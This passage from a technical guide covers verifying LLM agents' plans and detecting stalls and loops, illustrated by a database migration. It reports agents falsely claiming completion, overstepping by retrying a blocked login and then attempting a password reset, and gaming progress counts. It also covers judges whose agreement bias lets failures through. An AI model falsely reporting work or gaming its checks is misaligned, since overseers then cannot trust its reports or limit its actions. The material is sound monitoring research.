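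Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove this result as part of a theory of what agents cost to run. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the predicted improvement, q − p, the *verifier gain*. They compared it with the actual improvement for 144 pairs of models and found that it was a better predictor when the solver had ten attempts than when it had three.

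The formula is easier to use as odds:

q / (1 − q) = p / (1 − p) × a / b

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the verifier triples the odds that a plan is good. For a weak planner with p = 0.7, the odds rise from 7:3 to 7:1, which raises the share of good plans by 17.5 percentage points, from 0.7 to 0.875. For a strong planner with p = 0.95, the odds rise from 19:1 to 57:1, but the share rises only about three points, from 0.95 to 0.983, with 1.15 drafts on average. This fits Anthropic's finding that its evaluator became overhead on tasks the newer model already handled well.

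If a = b, the odds don't change. For example, a verifier that rejects half of all plans at random doubles the number of drafts without improving the accepted plans. If b is larger than a, checking makes the accepted plans worse.

It also matters whether the controller drafts a new plan after a rejection. If it stops after one rejected draft, 63 good plans in 100 go ahead, compared with 70 without the check. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found the same effect in coding agents. Filtering a single attempt through a model-based verifier cut the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt. The shop might still accept losing some good plans, because its bad plans would fall from 30 to 9 and a delayed migration can start the next day.

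### When the planner repeats its fault

If the planner has no information that orders will arrive during the copy, it may leave out those late orders in every draft. Each new draft then gives the verifier another chance to miss the same fault.

Take an extreme case in which the planner always writes a good plan for 70% of jobs and always writes a bad one for the other 30%. Suppose the verifier judges each draft independently, with a and b as before. The share of good plans among those accepted is then:

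| Drafts allowed | Independent drafts | Same fault every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 78.0% |
| No limit | 87.5% | 70.0% |

If a plan can be revised without limit, every bad plan eventually passes and the check is useless. A cap on revisions therefore protects quality as well as the budget.

Real models fall between these extremes. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B solved 128 maths problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have produced at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply between the steps of a calculation.

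Verifiers also repeat their mistakes. If a plan had to pass two independent checks, the odds that it was good would be multiplied by (a/b)², and at p = 0.7 the share of good plans among those that passed would reach 0.955. But about a third of the wrong maths answers that Iyengar examined were accepted as correct by at least six of eight judges, so a second check by a similar judge would have added little on those answers.

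A revision also differs from a fresh draft because the planner's input includes the objection. A precise objection may help the planner fix a fault it would otherwise repeat, so the formula can underestimate the benefit of a check. The formula can also overestimate the benefit if the planner spoils a good plan in response to a false rejection.

False rejections become a larger share of all rejections as the planner improves. In the p = 0.7 example, 21 of the 28 rejected plans (75%) are bad. At p = 0.95, only 27% are, so most rejections would send a good plan back for changes. Ghafouri (2026) calculated the same effect for the strongest judge in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*. If 5% of an agent's runs contained a fault, 63% of the judge's warnings would be correct, compared with only 25% if 1% did.

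### Comparing the gain with the cost of a bad plan

Let L be the loss from running a bad plan, d the cost of a draft and v the cost of a check. With s = pa + (1 − p)b for the chance that a draft passes, the expected costs are:

- **Without a check:** d + (1 − p)L
- **With a check and redrawing:** (d + v)/s + (1 − q)L

The check is worth its cost if (q − p)L is greater than (d + v)/s − d.

Suppose a check costs as much as a draft. This is a reasonable guess, since a yes-or-no check by GPT-6 Astra used 87% as many tokens as solving the step in Zhao and colleagues' tests. If 70% of draft plans are good (p = 0.7), checking adds the cost of 1.78 drafts and is worthwhile if a bad plan costs more than about 10 drafts. At p = 0.95, checking adds the cost of 1.30 drafts and is worthwhile only if a bad plan costs more than about 40 drafts.

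In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, execution usually cost about ten times as much as planning. At that ratio, avoiding wasted execution would by itself roughly cover the cost of checking the weaker planner's work. Checking the stronger planner's work is worth the cost only if a bad plan also does other damage. At ten cents a draft, the threshold is about $4, which the shop could lose on one missing order.

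L should include only losses that a better plan would prevent. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models a chain of agents in which a check can remove errors from an agent's input, but not errors the agent then makes. If most failures come from the agent's own errors, even a perfect check has little value. For the shop, L would leave out the harm from a malformed date in row 70,001.

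According to the same paper, the extra cost of a stronger check should be no more than the loss multiplied by the extra errors it removes. The shop already has a program that applies its state rules, so only the faults that program misses should count toward the judge's gain. If 95% of the plans that pass the program are good, the judge's gain is the three points calculated above, even if the planner's raw drafts are much worse.

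Checking every step costs more than checking the plan. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), coding agents that verified each of their own steps cost 3.0 to 3.9 times as much as agents with no verifier. Good checks can recover some of this cost by shortening the run, but the largest reductions observed were 17% and 19% for two models. A plan check runs only a few times per job, so it needs to save far less to be worthwhile.

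### Measuring the verifier with planted faults

The engineer can't read a and b from ordinary logs, because a rejected plan never runs and nobody learns whether it would have worked. Planting known faults in sound plans solves this problem. Software testers have long done the same with programs and call it *mutation testing*. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) traces the method to 1978 and cites later evidence that tests that catch planted faults also tend to catch real ones.

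For the shop, the procedure would be:

1. Collect plans from the planner and rehearse them on a copy of the database to confirm that they work.
2. Copy each sound plan and introduce one fault, such as moving the switch before the copy or deleting the step for late orders.
3. Make some harmless edits too, such as creating the new table before backing up the old one.
4. Send every version to a new verifier call, in the format the controller will use at night.
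5. Calculate a from the sound plans and b from the faulty ones. The verifier should accept the harmless edits as often as the originals.

Ghafouri used this method on agents that work with simulated hospital records. She took 193 correct runs, made 416 copies with one fault each and added 60 harmless edits. The faults included tenfold errors in a dose and skipped laboratory tests. Six open models judged the runs. In a separate study, *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026), judges reviewed 132 faulty and 60 sound mathematical models. Putting some of the measured rates into the formula gives:

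| Judge | a | b | Good plans among accepted, p = 0.7 | Mean drafts, p = 0.7 | Good plans among accepted, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative values | 90% | 30% | 87.5% | 1.39 | 98.3% |
| gpt-oss 20B (clinical) | 99% | 29% | 88.8% | 1.28 | 98.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B (clinical) | 97% | 15% | 93.8% | 1.38 | 99.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash (mathematical) | 80% | 8% | 95.7% | 1.71 | 99.5% |
| gpt-oss 120B (clinical) | 86% | 4% | 98.0% | 1.63 | 99.8% |

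None of these judges reviewed plans, so the shop can't use their figures as its own. But the figures show that the illustrative values are plausible, and that judges can differ a lot in b while needing a similar number of drafts.

Ghafouri ranks judges by *paired discrimination*, the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of their correct originals that it flags. In our notation, this is (1 − b) − (1 − a) = a − b. Gemma 3 27B scores higher on this measure (0.81) than gpt-oss 120B (0.77). But the formula depends on the ratio a/b, which is higher for gpt-oss 120B. When a failure is expensive, such as lost orders, gpt-oss 120B's lower b is worth the extra drafts.

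Sound plans are as important as faulty ones when testing a plan check. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested five judges on 400 runs of a simulated customer-support agent, 300 of which had a planted fault. An 8-billion-parameter judge caught 99% of the faults, the highest rate of the five, but it also flagged all 100 clean runs. On faulty runs alone it would have ranked first, even though it was the only judge that failed to separate faulty runs from clean ones.

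A judge can also seem to catch faults that it can't see. Mohammadi showed another judge only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The judge flagged 34 to 76% of runs with certain faults that left the reply unchanged, but it flagged the clean originals equally often. Likewise, a shop verifier that couldn't see the ten-minute limit on pauses might reject some plans with a 40-minute pause, but only for unrelated reasons.

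Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty about the false rejection rate. One of Mohammadi's better judges flagged none of the 100 clean runs, but its true rate could still be as high as 3.6% (the top of the 95% interval). With 20 clean plans and no false rejections, the upper limit would be 17%.

The engineer should also record b separately for each type of fault. Ghafouri's judges caught 95% of skipped laboratory tests on average, but only 49% of cases in which the agent misreported a value from the record. *EngTrace* (2025) planted faults in engineering solutions, and four judges marked at most about a third of the conceptual ones as errors. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) warns that a test dominated by easy faults makes a judge look better than it is. In the shop's case, a verifier that catches ten misspelled table names might still miss that nobody copies the late orders.

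### Why another model's plans can flatter the verifier

A fresh context avoids the bias that Khullar and colleagues found, but testing a verifier on another model's plans can still hide its weaknesses. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models as solvers and verifiers on nine sets of problems. Verifiers were more likely to accept a wrong answer when it resembled the answers they would have given. Stronger models accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

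The error can be large enough to change the decision. Suppose the engineer measures a = 0.9 and b = 0.3 on another model's plans, but the verifier accepts 60% of the shop planner's bad plans. At p = 0.7, the true share of accepted plans that are good is 0.778. This is a gain of about 8 points, less than half the gain calculated from the measured rates.

An unchanged verifier can also catch a smaller share of bad plans when the planner improves. Iyengar compared 17 models on a programming benchmark with a basic set of tests and a stricter one. Of the wrong programs, 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's and 31% of GPT-4o's passed the basic tests. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports the same pattern with model-based verifiers. Stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes, so their errors are harder to catch. The shop should therefore measure b again whenever it changes the planner, even though the new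 planner's p is probably higher.

Using a script to plant faults in the shop planner's own sound plans only partly solves the problem, because the planner might never make those faults. In Mohammadi's study, a judge caught 44 of 50 planted cases of an agent stopping too early. When a model drove the agent, a program flagged 13 real runs, all for stopping too early, and the judge caught only six of them. The other seven had ended with a reply that read like a resolution. The engineer should therefore add every bad draft the planner produces to the test set.

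### A judge that rejected every plan

Afoud and Wu's pilot shows how a plan judge can fail by being too strict. The full pilot compared five versions of the agent on the same five questions, with Llama 3.1 8B in every role. Its *guards* are rules that control the loop without checking correctness, such as the rule against repeating an action.

| Version | Runs | Correct | No answer | Cut off by the provider |
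|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Planner | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Guards and gates | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Planner, guards and gates | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Planner, guards, gates and judges | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The last version had one judge for plans and another for answers. The plan judge was active in five of that version's seven runs. It rejected the plan in all five because the plan didn't guarantee what a search would find, which no plan could do. After the planner ran out of attempts, the controller gave the whole question to the executor without a plan.

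Those five runs had the same outcomes as the version with no planner, at a higher cost. The judge seems to have helped by accident, because the plans were harmful. Across the pilot, runs that executed a plan gave a correct answer 1 time in 12, compared with 12 times in 15 for runs without one. But a judge that rejects every plan has a = b = 0. It can't identify a good plan, and the shop would get the same result more cheaply by removing the planner.

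Most of the corrections came from gates, which rejected 24 outputs. Eight of those rejections led to a correction. The judges rejected three results, and one of those rejections led to a correction. Afoud and Wu count a correction when the agent retries with a different answer and the verifier accepts it, so a corrected answer may still be wrong. The judges' one correction came after an executor submitted an unfilled placeholder as its answer. Afoud and Wu later wrote a three-line gate for that error. They recommend using a judge during development and writing a gate for each error it catches repeatedly.

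Afoud and Wu warn against drawing statistical conclusions from 47 runs on five questions, some of them exact repeats. The judge rejected five plans out of five, which is consistent with a judge that would accept up to about half of all plans. Every version with gates also had the guards, so the pilot can't separate their effects. One author built all five versions, and the scoring was not blind.

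Larger models over-reject too. In *Veritas*, generated checks for 33 command-line tasks accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. *VerifierBench* (2026) found that between 88 and 96% of false rejections came from checks that failed every solution to their task. An average a of 0.8 could therefore come from a verifier that accepts every sound plan on four jobs and none on the fifth. More drafts won't help with that fifth job, so the shop should test its verifier on several sound plans for this migration rather than rely on an average from other work.

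## Detecting a stall from the verifier's reports

Once the shop's plan passes its checks, the agent starts copying orders, and the verifier switches from checking proposals to checking finished work. Each report covers one narrow point, such as whether batch 7 is in the new table. A controller can compare reports over time to check whether the job is advancing. If the same batch fails three checks in a row, or an hour passes without a newly accepted batch, the agent may have stalled.

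### Turning verdicts into a measure of progress

The most direct measure of progress is the number of subtasks the verifier has accepted. In the order-table job, the subtasks are the steps of the plan and the 24 batches within the copying step. A coding agent's controller can count the tests the program passes. Both counts also indicate how much work is left.

If the verifier rejects batch 7 for a malformed date, then for a missing customer number, then for a wrong total, the agent is probably fixing one fault after another. Three rejections for the same malformed date suggest that its repairs aren't working. The controller should compare the rules named in the reports rather than the wording, because the verifier may phrase the same objection differently each time.

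For an agent that revises a text or a program, the controller can also measure how much changes between versions, for example by counting the characters inserted, deleted or replaced. If the changes shrink towards nothing while the verifier is still rejecting the latest version, the agent has stalled.

*SearchOS-V1* (2026) turns two such measures into an exact rule. Its agents search for information to fill in a table. After each step, a program calculates coverage, which is how much of the table has supported answers, and counts the pieces of evidence collected so far. With Δ for the change in one step, the run has stalled over the last w steps if:

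Σ Δcoverage = 0 and Σ Δevidence = 0

An agent that has found new evidence is not stalled, even if it hasn't filled another cell. The program applies this rule outside the prompts, so it works the same way for every model. It also tracks *budget pressure*, which is the fraction used so far of the allowed steps, searches or time, whichever is highest. A slow run can have high budget pressure without being stalled.

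### Magentic-One's ledgers and stall counter

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft Research system that uses judgments about progress to decide when to abandon a plan. One model, the *Orchestrator*, both plans and judges. It directs four workers that browse the web, read files, write code and run it. The Orchestrator works in two nested loops.

The outer loop starts with the user's request. The Orchestrator writes a *task ledger* containing the facts it already has, facts to look up, facts to work out and educated guesses. It then adds a plan assigning each step to a worker. Neither the Orchestrator nor the workers have to follow the plan exactly.

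The inner loop handles one instruction at a time. On each pass, the Orchestrator reads the task ledger and the conversation so far, then writes a *progress ledger* by answering five questions:

1. Is the whole request complete?
2. Is the team repeating itself?
3. Is the team getting closer to the goal?
4. Which worker should act next?
5. What should that worker do?

If the team is repeating itself or isn't making progress, the *stall counter* goes up by one. While the counter is at 2 or below, the Orchestrator sends the next instruction. Once it exceeds 2, the inner loop ends. This lets the agents recover from a small error or brief uncertainty without losing their plan.

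When the inner loop ends this way, the Orchestrator reflects on what may have gone wrong, what it has learned and what it could do differently, then updates the task ledger and revises the plan. All the agents clear their contexts, which removes the failed attempts, and the inner loop starts again with the lessons kept in the task ledger. The run ends when the Orchestrator judges the request complete or reaches a limit on attempts or time. It then gives a final answer or its best guess. A best guess may be acceptable for a quiz question but not for a migration.

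The paper's description of the counter gives no rule for lowering it after a productive step, so builders have to choose one. If a productive step resets the counter to zero, a team that advances on every third step can continue indefinitely, whereas if it lowers the counter by one, that team's counter reaches 3 on the fifth step. A reset suits a job with a reliable measure of remaining work, because a team that keeps advancing will eventually finish. Lowering by one is safer when a judge decides what counts as progress, because a mistaken "yes" subtracts only one from the count.

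Magentic-One's scores are now out of date. With GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024, it correctly answered 38% of the test questions in GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require web browsing, files and code. People correctly answered 92%. With GPT-4o alone, it completed 32.8% of the tasks in WebArena, which take place on simulated websites.

Fourney and colleagues also tested a version without the full ledgers, and performance on GAIA's validation questions fell by 31%. This must be a relative drop, since removing only the file reader cut performance by 39%, more than the GPT-4o version's whole score on the test questions (32%). The simpler Orchestrator only chose which worker acted next, so the change removed planning, progress tracking and explicit instructions to the workers as well as stall detection. Any of the other three could account for much of the loss, so the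 result doesn't isolate the effect of stall detection.

The full system still had trouble with stalls. Fourney and colleagues had GPT-4o write a post-mortem for each run and sort the faults into types. The most common was "persistent-inefficient-actions", such as repeating a failed web search without changing the query. The next most common was marking work as complete without enough checks. They did not compare runs with and without the counter, so we can't tell from the logs how many stalls it cut short.

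A limit on steps also doesn't limit the harm each step can do. During development, a configuration error stopped the agents from logging in to a test website. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, and then they tried to reset its password.

### The order-table job stops at 80,000 rows

The shop can use the same design with one executor. Suppose each pass through the inner loop allows up to eight batches. After each pass, a gate counts the *verified rows*, which are the rows in the new table that match the old table. The controller resets the stall counter to zero whenever this number rises.

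The copy goes well until the new database runs out of disk space. The executor doesn't know this, because the only error it receives is that the write timed out:

| Step | What the executor did | Verified rows | Repeating? | Advancing? | Stall counter | Controller's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copied batches 1 to 8 | 40,000 | No | Yes | 0 | Continue |
| 2 | Repaired the date in row 70,001 and copied batches 9 to 16 | 80,000 | No | Yes | 0 | Continue |
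| 3 | Sent batch 17, which timed out | 80,000 | No | No | 1 | Continue |
| 4 | Sent batch 17 in five smaller parts, which all timed out | 80,000 | No | No | 2 | Continue |
| 5 | Opened a new connection and sent batch 17, which timed out | 80,000 | No | No | 3 | Break and replan |

The ledger's other answers don't affect the decision here. The request is incomplete throughout, the executor always acts next, and each instruction appears as the following row's action.

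The loop breaks after step 5, the third step without progress. A controller that breaks as soon as the counter reaches 2 would stop after step 4, so the engineer should test the boundary. The threshold of 2 comes from Magentic-One, and the shop could set its own from recorded runs. The executor tried something different each time, so a rule that detects only identical actions would have missed this stall.

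In the reflection that follows, the planner can compare the three failures. Changing the batch size and the connection made no difference, so the fault is probably in the new database. The planner records in the task ledger that 80,000 rows are verified and that batch 17 timed out under three methods. It also records a guess that the disk is full. The revised plan starts by checking the free space. The executor's context has been cleared, but the new table still holds the rows already copied, so the plan also has to continue from batch 17.

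The gate should measure progress, since it can count rows more reliably than a model can. The planner can still choose the next instruction. The controller also needs a different measure of progress for each part of the plan. The number of verified rows stays at zero while the executor makes the backup, so a rule based on rows alone would report a stall before the copy had started.

### Checking what each action was expected to change

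A controller that relies on the row count can detect a stall only after several steps. It can get an earlier warning by having the agent state what an action should change and then checking whether that change happened. Zhu, Che and colleagues tested this method, called *expectation-observation consistency verification*, in *As Expected?* (November 2026). They used it mainly to save tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

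In one system, the model writes up to five actions in a single call, each with a short description of its expected result. The controller carries out the first action and compares the result with the description. If they match, it continues to the next action without calling the model again; otherwise, it discards the remaining actions and asks the model for new ones. Actions that only look for information don't need an expected result, because the agent can't predict what it will find.

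In one example, the model planned to put a cup in an oven, turn the oven on and wait. The oven door was closed, so the cup never went in. An agent without the check turned on the empty oven anyway. The agent that had the check found that the first result didn't match its expectation, and replanned.

Zhu and colleagues compared this method with an agent that chose one action per call and one that ran its batches unchecked. The tests used ALFWorld's text-based chores, ScienceWorld's text-based school experiments and EB-Habitat's household robot tasks with images. The scores are averages over two or three models, on a scale of 0 to 100:

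| Benchmark | One action per call | Unchecked batches | Batches with expectations | Token cost relative to one action per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 88.8 | 83.6 | 88.6 | 65% |
| ScienceWorld | 89.4 | 82.6 | 88.9 | 69% |
| EB-Habitat | 66.9 | 56.6 | 67.8 | 71% |

The check recovered nearly all the performance that batching had lost, while keeping much of the saving. An agent with the check did no better than one that looked at every result before acting. Across 28 matched comparisons, the average difference between the two agents was 0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.43.

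Checking results against expectations also caught problems that error messages missed. In a test with one model on each text benchmark, this method scored 3.7 and 5.2 points higher than replanning only when the environment reported a failure. The shop has the same problem when a copy command skips rows and ends without an error.

The verifier's accuracy depended on what it had to recognise. For text, a program measured how similar in meaning the expectation and the result were, and made few or no errors on 300 labelled pairs from each benchmark. For images, a model made the comparison. Zhu and colleagues divided 300 image cases into easy ones, in which the action had failed and changed nothing, and hard ones, in which it had changed something that might or might not match the expectation. The verifier was right in 202 of 232 easy cases (87%) and 44 of 68 hard cases (65%).

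An agent whose actions change nothing produces mostly easy cases for the verifier, which is fairly encouraging for stall detection. But a single mismatch is weak evidence of a stall. In the image tests, the verifier found that only 29% of the checked results matched expectations, even though the agents did as well as those that took one action per call. A controller should look for repeated mismatches and confirm that measured progress has also stopped.

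A match doesn't prove progress either. Zhu and colleagues point out that an action can have exactly its expected effect and still be part of the wrong strategy. If the shop's executor predicts only that "the command will run", the prediction will nearly always match the result. A better prediction for batch 17 is that verified rows will rise from 80,000 to 85,000. A gate should compare the numbers, because a program that measures similarity of meaning may score two sentences as almost identical when they differ only in a number.

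The agent's forecast of progress should never replace the measurement. *Stuck in Place* (2026) shows the danger in a different type of planner, which pushes blocks using a learned model of the physical world. In four test settings, at least 97% of its failures were stalls. The planner kept predicting that its next actions would bring the block closer to the goal, but the block had stopped moving.

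### Asking a model how far the job has got

Many jobs have no simple measure of progress, such as a row count, so builders often ask the agent for its own estimate. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested such reports in simulated customer support for a telecoms company. The agent had to end every reply with a tag showing whether it was gathering information, ready to act, partly done or finished. A program determined the right tag from the state of the simulated systems, but it accepted either of the first two before the agent had changed anything.

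GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave the right tag at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but only 6 to 12% of the time during the task. Most of their wrong mid-task tags named a stage they had already passed, so a controller that relied on them could flag a stall when the run was progressing normally. GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model, got every mid-task tag right once the researchers removed some extra formatting. But it correctly tagged only 48% of completed tasks, so an agent could keep working after the task was done.

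Models also reported completion too early under some conditions. In a scripted test of nine models, the researchers removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the same work remained. Similarly, if a shop told its executor that another team would add disk space, the executor might falsely report completion at 80,000 rows. Wang and colleagues recommend checking progress reports against an independent record wherever one exists.

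Asking an agent to estimate its progress can make it perform worse. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that when agents estimated their progress before each action in WebShop, a simulated online store, success fell from 57.4% to 53.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 42.8% to 36.3% for GPT-5.1. In one case, the agent treated a product colour as already selected, estimated that it was 80% done and made a bad purchase.

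The same models scored higher, at 59.6% and 47.3%, when their prompts included completed runs with progress estimates written after the outcome was known. With random estimates instead, they scored 57.8% and 45.3%, so some of the benefit came from the examples themselves. The shop could avoid the risk by keeping any model-written estimate in the controller's ledger and out of the executor's prompt.

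A separate judge can score the run instead. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to give every turn after the first a stagnation score between 0 and 1, where 0 means the agent has taken a completely new direction. This scale is useful for finding repetition, but an agent can try something new without making progress. In the order-table job, smaller batches and a new connection would probably both get low stagnation scores, even though neither moved any rows.

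In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained two much cheaper monitors for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The Stuck Monitor reads the agent's latest reasoning and actions and estimates whether the agent has stopped making progress. The Milestone Monitor also reads the task and looks for points where the agent has completed a meaningful part of it. A stronger model then checks the work at those points.

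The Milestone Monitor is meant to catch *silent drift*, in which an agent takes sensible-looking steps towards the wrong result. For example, the shop's executor might copy every batch without errors, but into a test database. It wouldn't look stuck, but a check after the first few batches could find the mistake.

On held-out data, the Stuck Monitor's F1 score was 91.5%, compared with 62.0% for the Milestone Monitor. Another language model wrote the labels, so these scores measure agreement with that model rather than with the true state of the task. In the ablation tests, which handed control to a stronger model when a monitor raised an alarm, using both monitors worked better than using either alone. Checking at predicted milestones and stalls also worked better than checking at fixed intervals. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, the success rate was 58.2% at about 5 cents a task, compared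 with 55.1% at 7 cents for fixed intervals.

*Process reward models* score each step by how much it helps the agent succeed. *AgentPRM* (2025) trains one to consider two things: promise, which is the chance of eventual success after an action, and progress from one step to the next. If s is the current state, a is the action and r is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, promise is:

Q(s, a) = E[r | s, a]

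In the order-table job, promise should rise as batches arrive and fall as more attempts to send batch 17 time out. A controller could treat several steps without a rise as a warning. But the model has to be trained on many similar runs, which the shop doesn't have.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that human labels for individual steps are extremely expensive and that trained reward models often work poorly on new tasks. It instead scores each step by comparing a model after reinforcement learning with a reference version of the same model. This needs no separate reward model, but it needs access to both versions, which customers of commercial models normally lack.

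### Judges that mistake activity for progress

The stall counter fails if the judge answers "yes" whenever the agent has been busy. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) found that models reviewing recordings of agents at work had a strong tendency to judge them too favorably, which the paper calls *agreement bias*. Some detected only about half of the failed runs. Majority votes and extra reasoning didn't solve the problem, and the bias grew when the agent was more capable than its verifier.

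The tests covered whole runs rather than single steps, but suppose the shop's judge detected only half of the stalled steps. If every mistaken "yes" reset the counter, and the mistakes were independent, it would take an average of 14 stalled steps to get three correct verdicts in a row. With a judge that was right 90% of the time, the average would be less than four.

Andrade and colleagues reduced the bias by having the verifier describe what good work on the task would look like before it read what the agent had done. This raised failure detection by up to 25 percentage points. Before it sees the executor's report, the shop's judge could write down what a successful copy of batch 17 should leave in the new table.

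Better instructions can't help if the evidence isn't in the report. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent repeatedly edit a sign-up website to attract more customers. A separate program simulated visitors and counted sign-ups, but the agent couldn't access the program or see its results. In all 54 cycles, the agent described its change as an improvement, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them.

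A stronger model then judged each change using the full text of the site, the edits and its own earlier verdicts. It was told to reject by default and that attractive additions could reduce sign-ups. Even so, 44% of the changes it accepted made the results worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On a control task where the files showed whether the agent had succeeded, the same judge accepted no false improvements.

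This was a small pilot with simulated customers, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the contrast between the two tasks supports Park and Choi's conclusion that access to the outside result can matter more than the judge's quality. A judge that reads only the shop executor's log lacks that access, since the log may show that batch 17 arrived when it didn't. The judge needs to query the new table or receive a row count from a program that does.

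### Exploration that looks like a stall

A strict measure can also interrupt useful work. Suppose that at step 4 the executor had checked the database's free space instead of sending smaller batches. The number of verified rows would have stayed at 80,000, so the counter would have gone up to 2. But the executor would have found the cause of the failure, which is more useful than another attempt to send the rows.

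The rule in *SearchOS-V1* allows for this by counting new evidence as well as completed work. The shop could similarly let the executor record a finding in the ledger, such as "the disk has no free space", and have the verifier confirm it. A confirmed finding that changes the next action could leave the counter unchanged. It shouldn't reset the counter, or an agent could avoid replanning indefinitely by reading one log after another.

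Repetition can also be productive. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) instructs its judge to heavily penalise real loops, in which identical steps add nothing, but only slightly penalise benign repetitions, in which variations on a strategy bring further progress. The shop's executor sends nearly the same command for every batch, but it isn't stuck as long as the number of verified rows keeps rising.

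### Satisfying the measure without advancing the job

An agent can also improve its score without doing the work the score is supposed to represent. Park and Choi's experiment grew out of a six-week deployment in which the system's own verdicts rewarded new analysis. The system accepted every cycle it evaluated while real-world results stagnated. The agent's behaviour changed after the operators tied acceptance to those results. This was a single deployment without a control group, so it is better as an illustration than as proof.

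The shop's measures have similar weaknesses. If the controller counts every row in the new table, copying batch 16 twice looks like 5,000 rows of progress. If it counts accepted subtasks, the executor can divide batch 17 into "inspect", "prepare" and "review", and complete all three without moving an order. If it counts any increase since the last check, deleting a batch and copying it again registers as progress each time. The executor can also do this by accident, through a mistaken retry.

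The controller can prevent these errors by counting each order number once, and only if the order's contents match the old table. It should take the list of subtasks from the approved plan and compare each count with the highest count so far. The query should run under credentials that the executor can't use, and the executor shouldn't be able to edit the ledger.

Even this count covers only the 120,000 orders that were in the old table when the copy began. When it reaches 120,000, the controller has to start measuring step s4 by how many of the orders added or changed after the copy began are still missing from the new table or differ there.

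## Detecting repeated actions with fixed rules

Checking for repetition takes less preparation than measuring progress. The controller compares each new action with earlier ones in a log, using the same few lines of code for the backup, the copy and the final comparison. These rules detect loops but not other stalls.

### How often agents repeat themselves

MAST classifies failures in multi-agent systems into 14 types and draws on more than 1,600 recorded runs, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists step repetition, one of these types, at 15.7%, though *Maat* (2026) warns that MAST's percentages have changed between revisions. In the runs that *Think Locally, Explain Globally* examined, step repetition was the most common failure for all three models, but it hardly distinguished successful runs from failed ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared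 in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones.

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gets a better signal by counting a repeat only if the same call returns the same result as before. Across six models, runs with such a repeat failed 59.5% of the time on average, compared with 33.4% for runs without one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%. Hard tasks may cause both loops and failures, so the gap doesn't show how many failures the loops caused.

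Loops also became more common when the surrounding program summarised the agent's history to save space. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the share of runs with a loop rose from 29.0% to 57.3%. The controller should therefore keep its log outside the model's context, so that summarising the history doesn't shorten the log.

### Identical calls, identical errors and alternating actions

The simplest rule raises an alarm when the agent calls the same tool with the same arguments several times in a row. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, applied this rule to two unnamed models that government AI institutes had tested on cybersecurity challenges. They counted three identical calls in a row as repetition and found it in 12.4% of Model F's samples and 28.9% of Model E's. Model E still solved more challenges, so the model that loops more isn't necessarily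 the worse choice.

Other systems allow more repeats. In the coding agent from *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five byte-identical calls in a row trigger a reminder to try something else, and eight identical failing calls end the run. Any change in the arguments restarts the count, so the agent can read a long file in sections without triggering either rule. All the experiments used the same thresholds, so the results don't show whether five works better than three.

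A rule that checks only consecutive calls misses repeats when the agent does something else in between. OpenDev, a coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026), therefore checks the last 20 calls. It compares them using MD5 hashes, which are short fingerprints of each call's tool name and arguments. If one fingerprint appears three times, OpenDev adds a warning to the conversation and skips the call. If the agent tries the call again, OpenDev pauses and asks the user whether to allow it. Bui added the pause because a model can ignore a warning but can't act while the program is stopped. At the shop, nobody would answer OpenDev's question until morning.

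*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for an even stricter window. With aᵢ for the action at step i, t for the current step and W for the window's length:

loop detected ⟺ there are steps i < j ≤ t with hash(aᵢ) = hash(aⱼ) and j − i ≤ W

A single repeat triggers this rule. If the shop's executor ran the same row-count query after every batch, this rule would raise an alarm at the second batch and OpenDev's would at the third, even though the count was rising each time.

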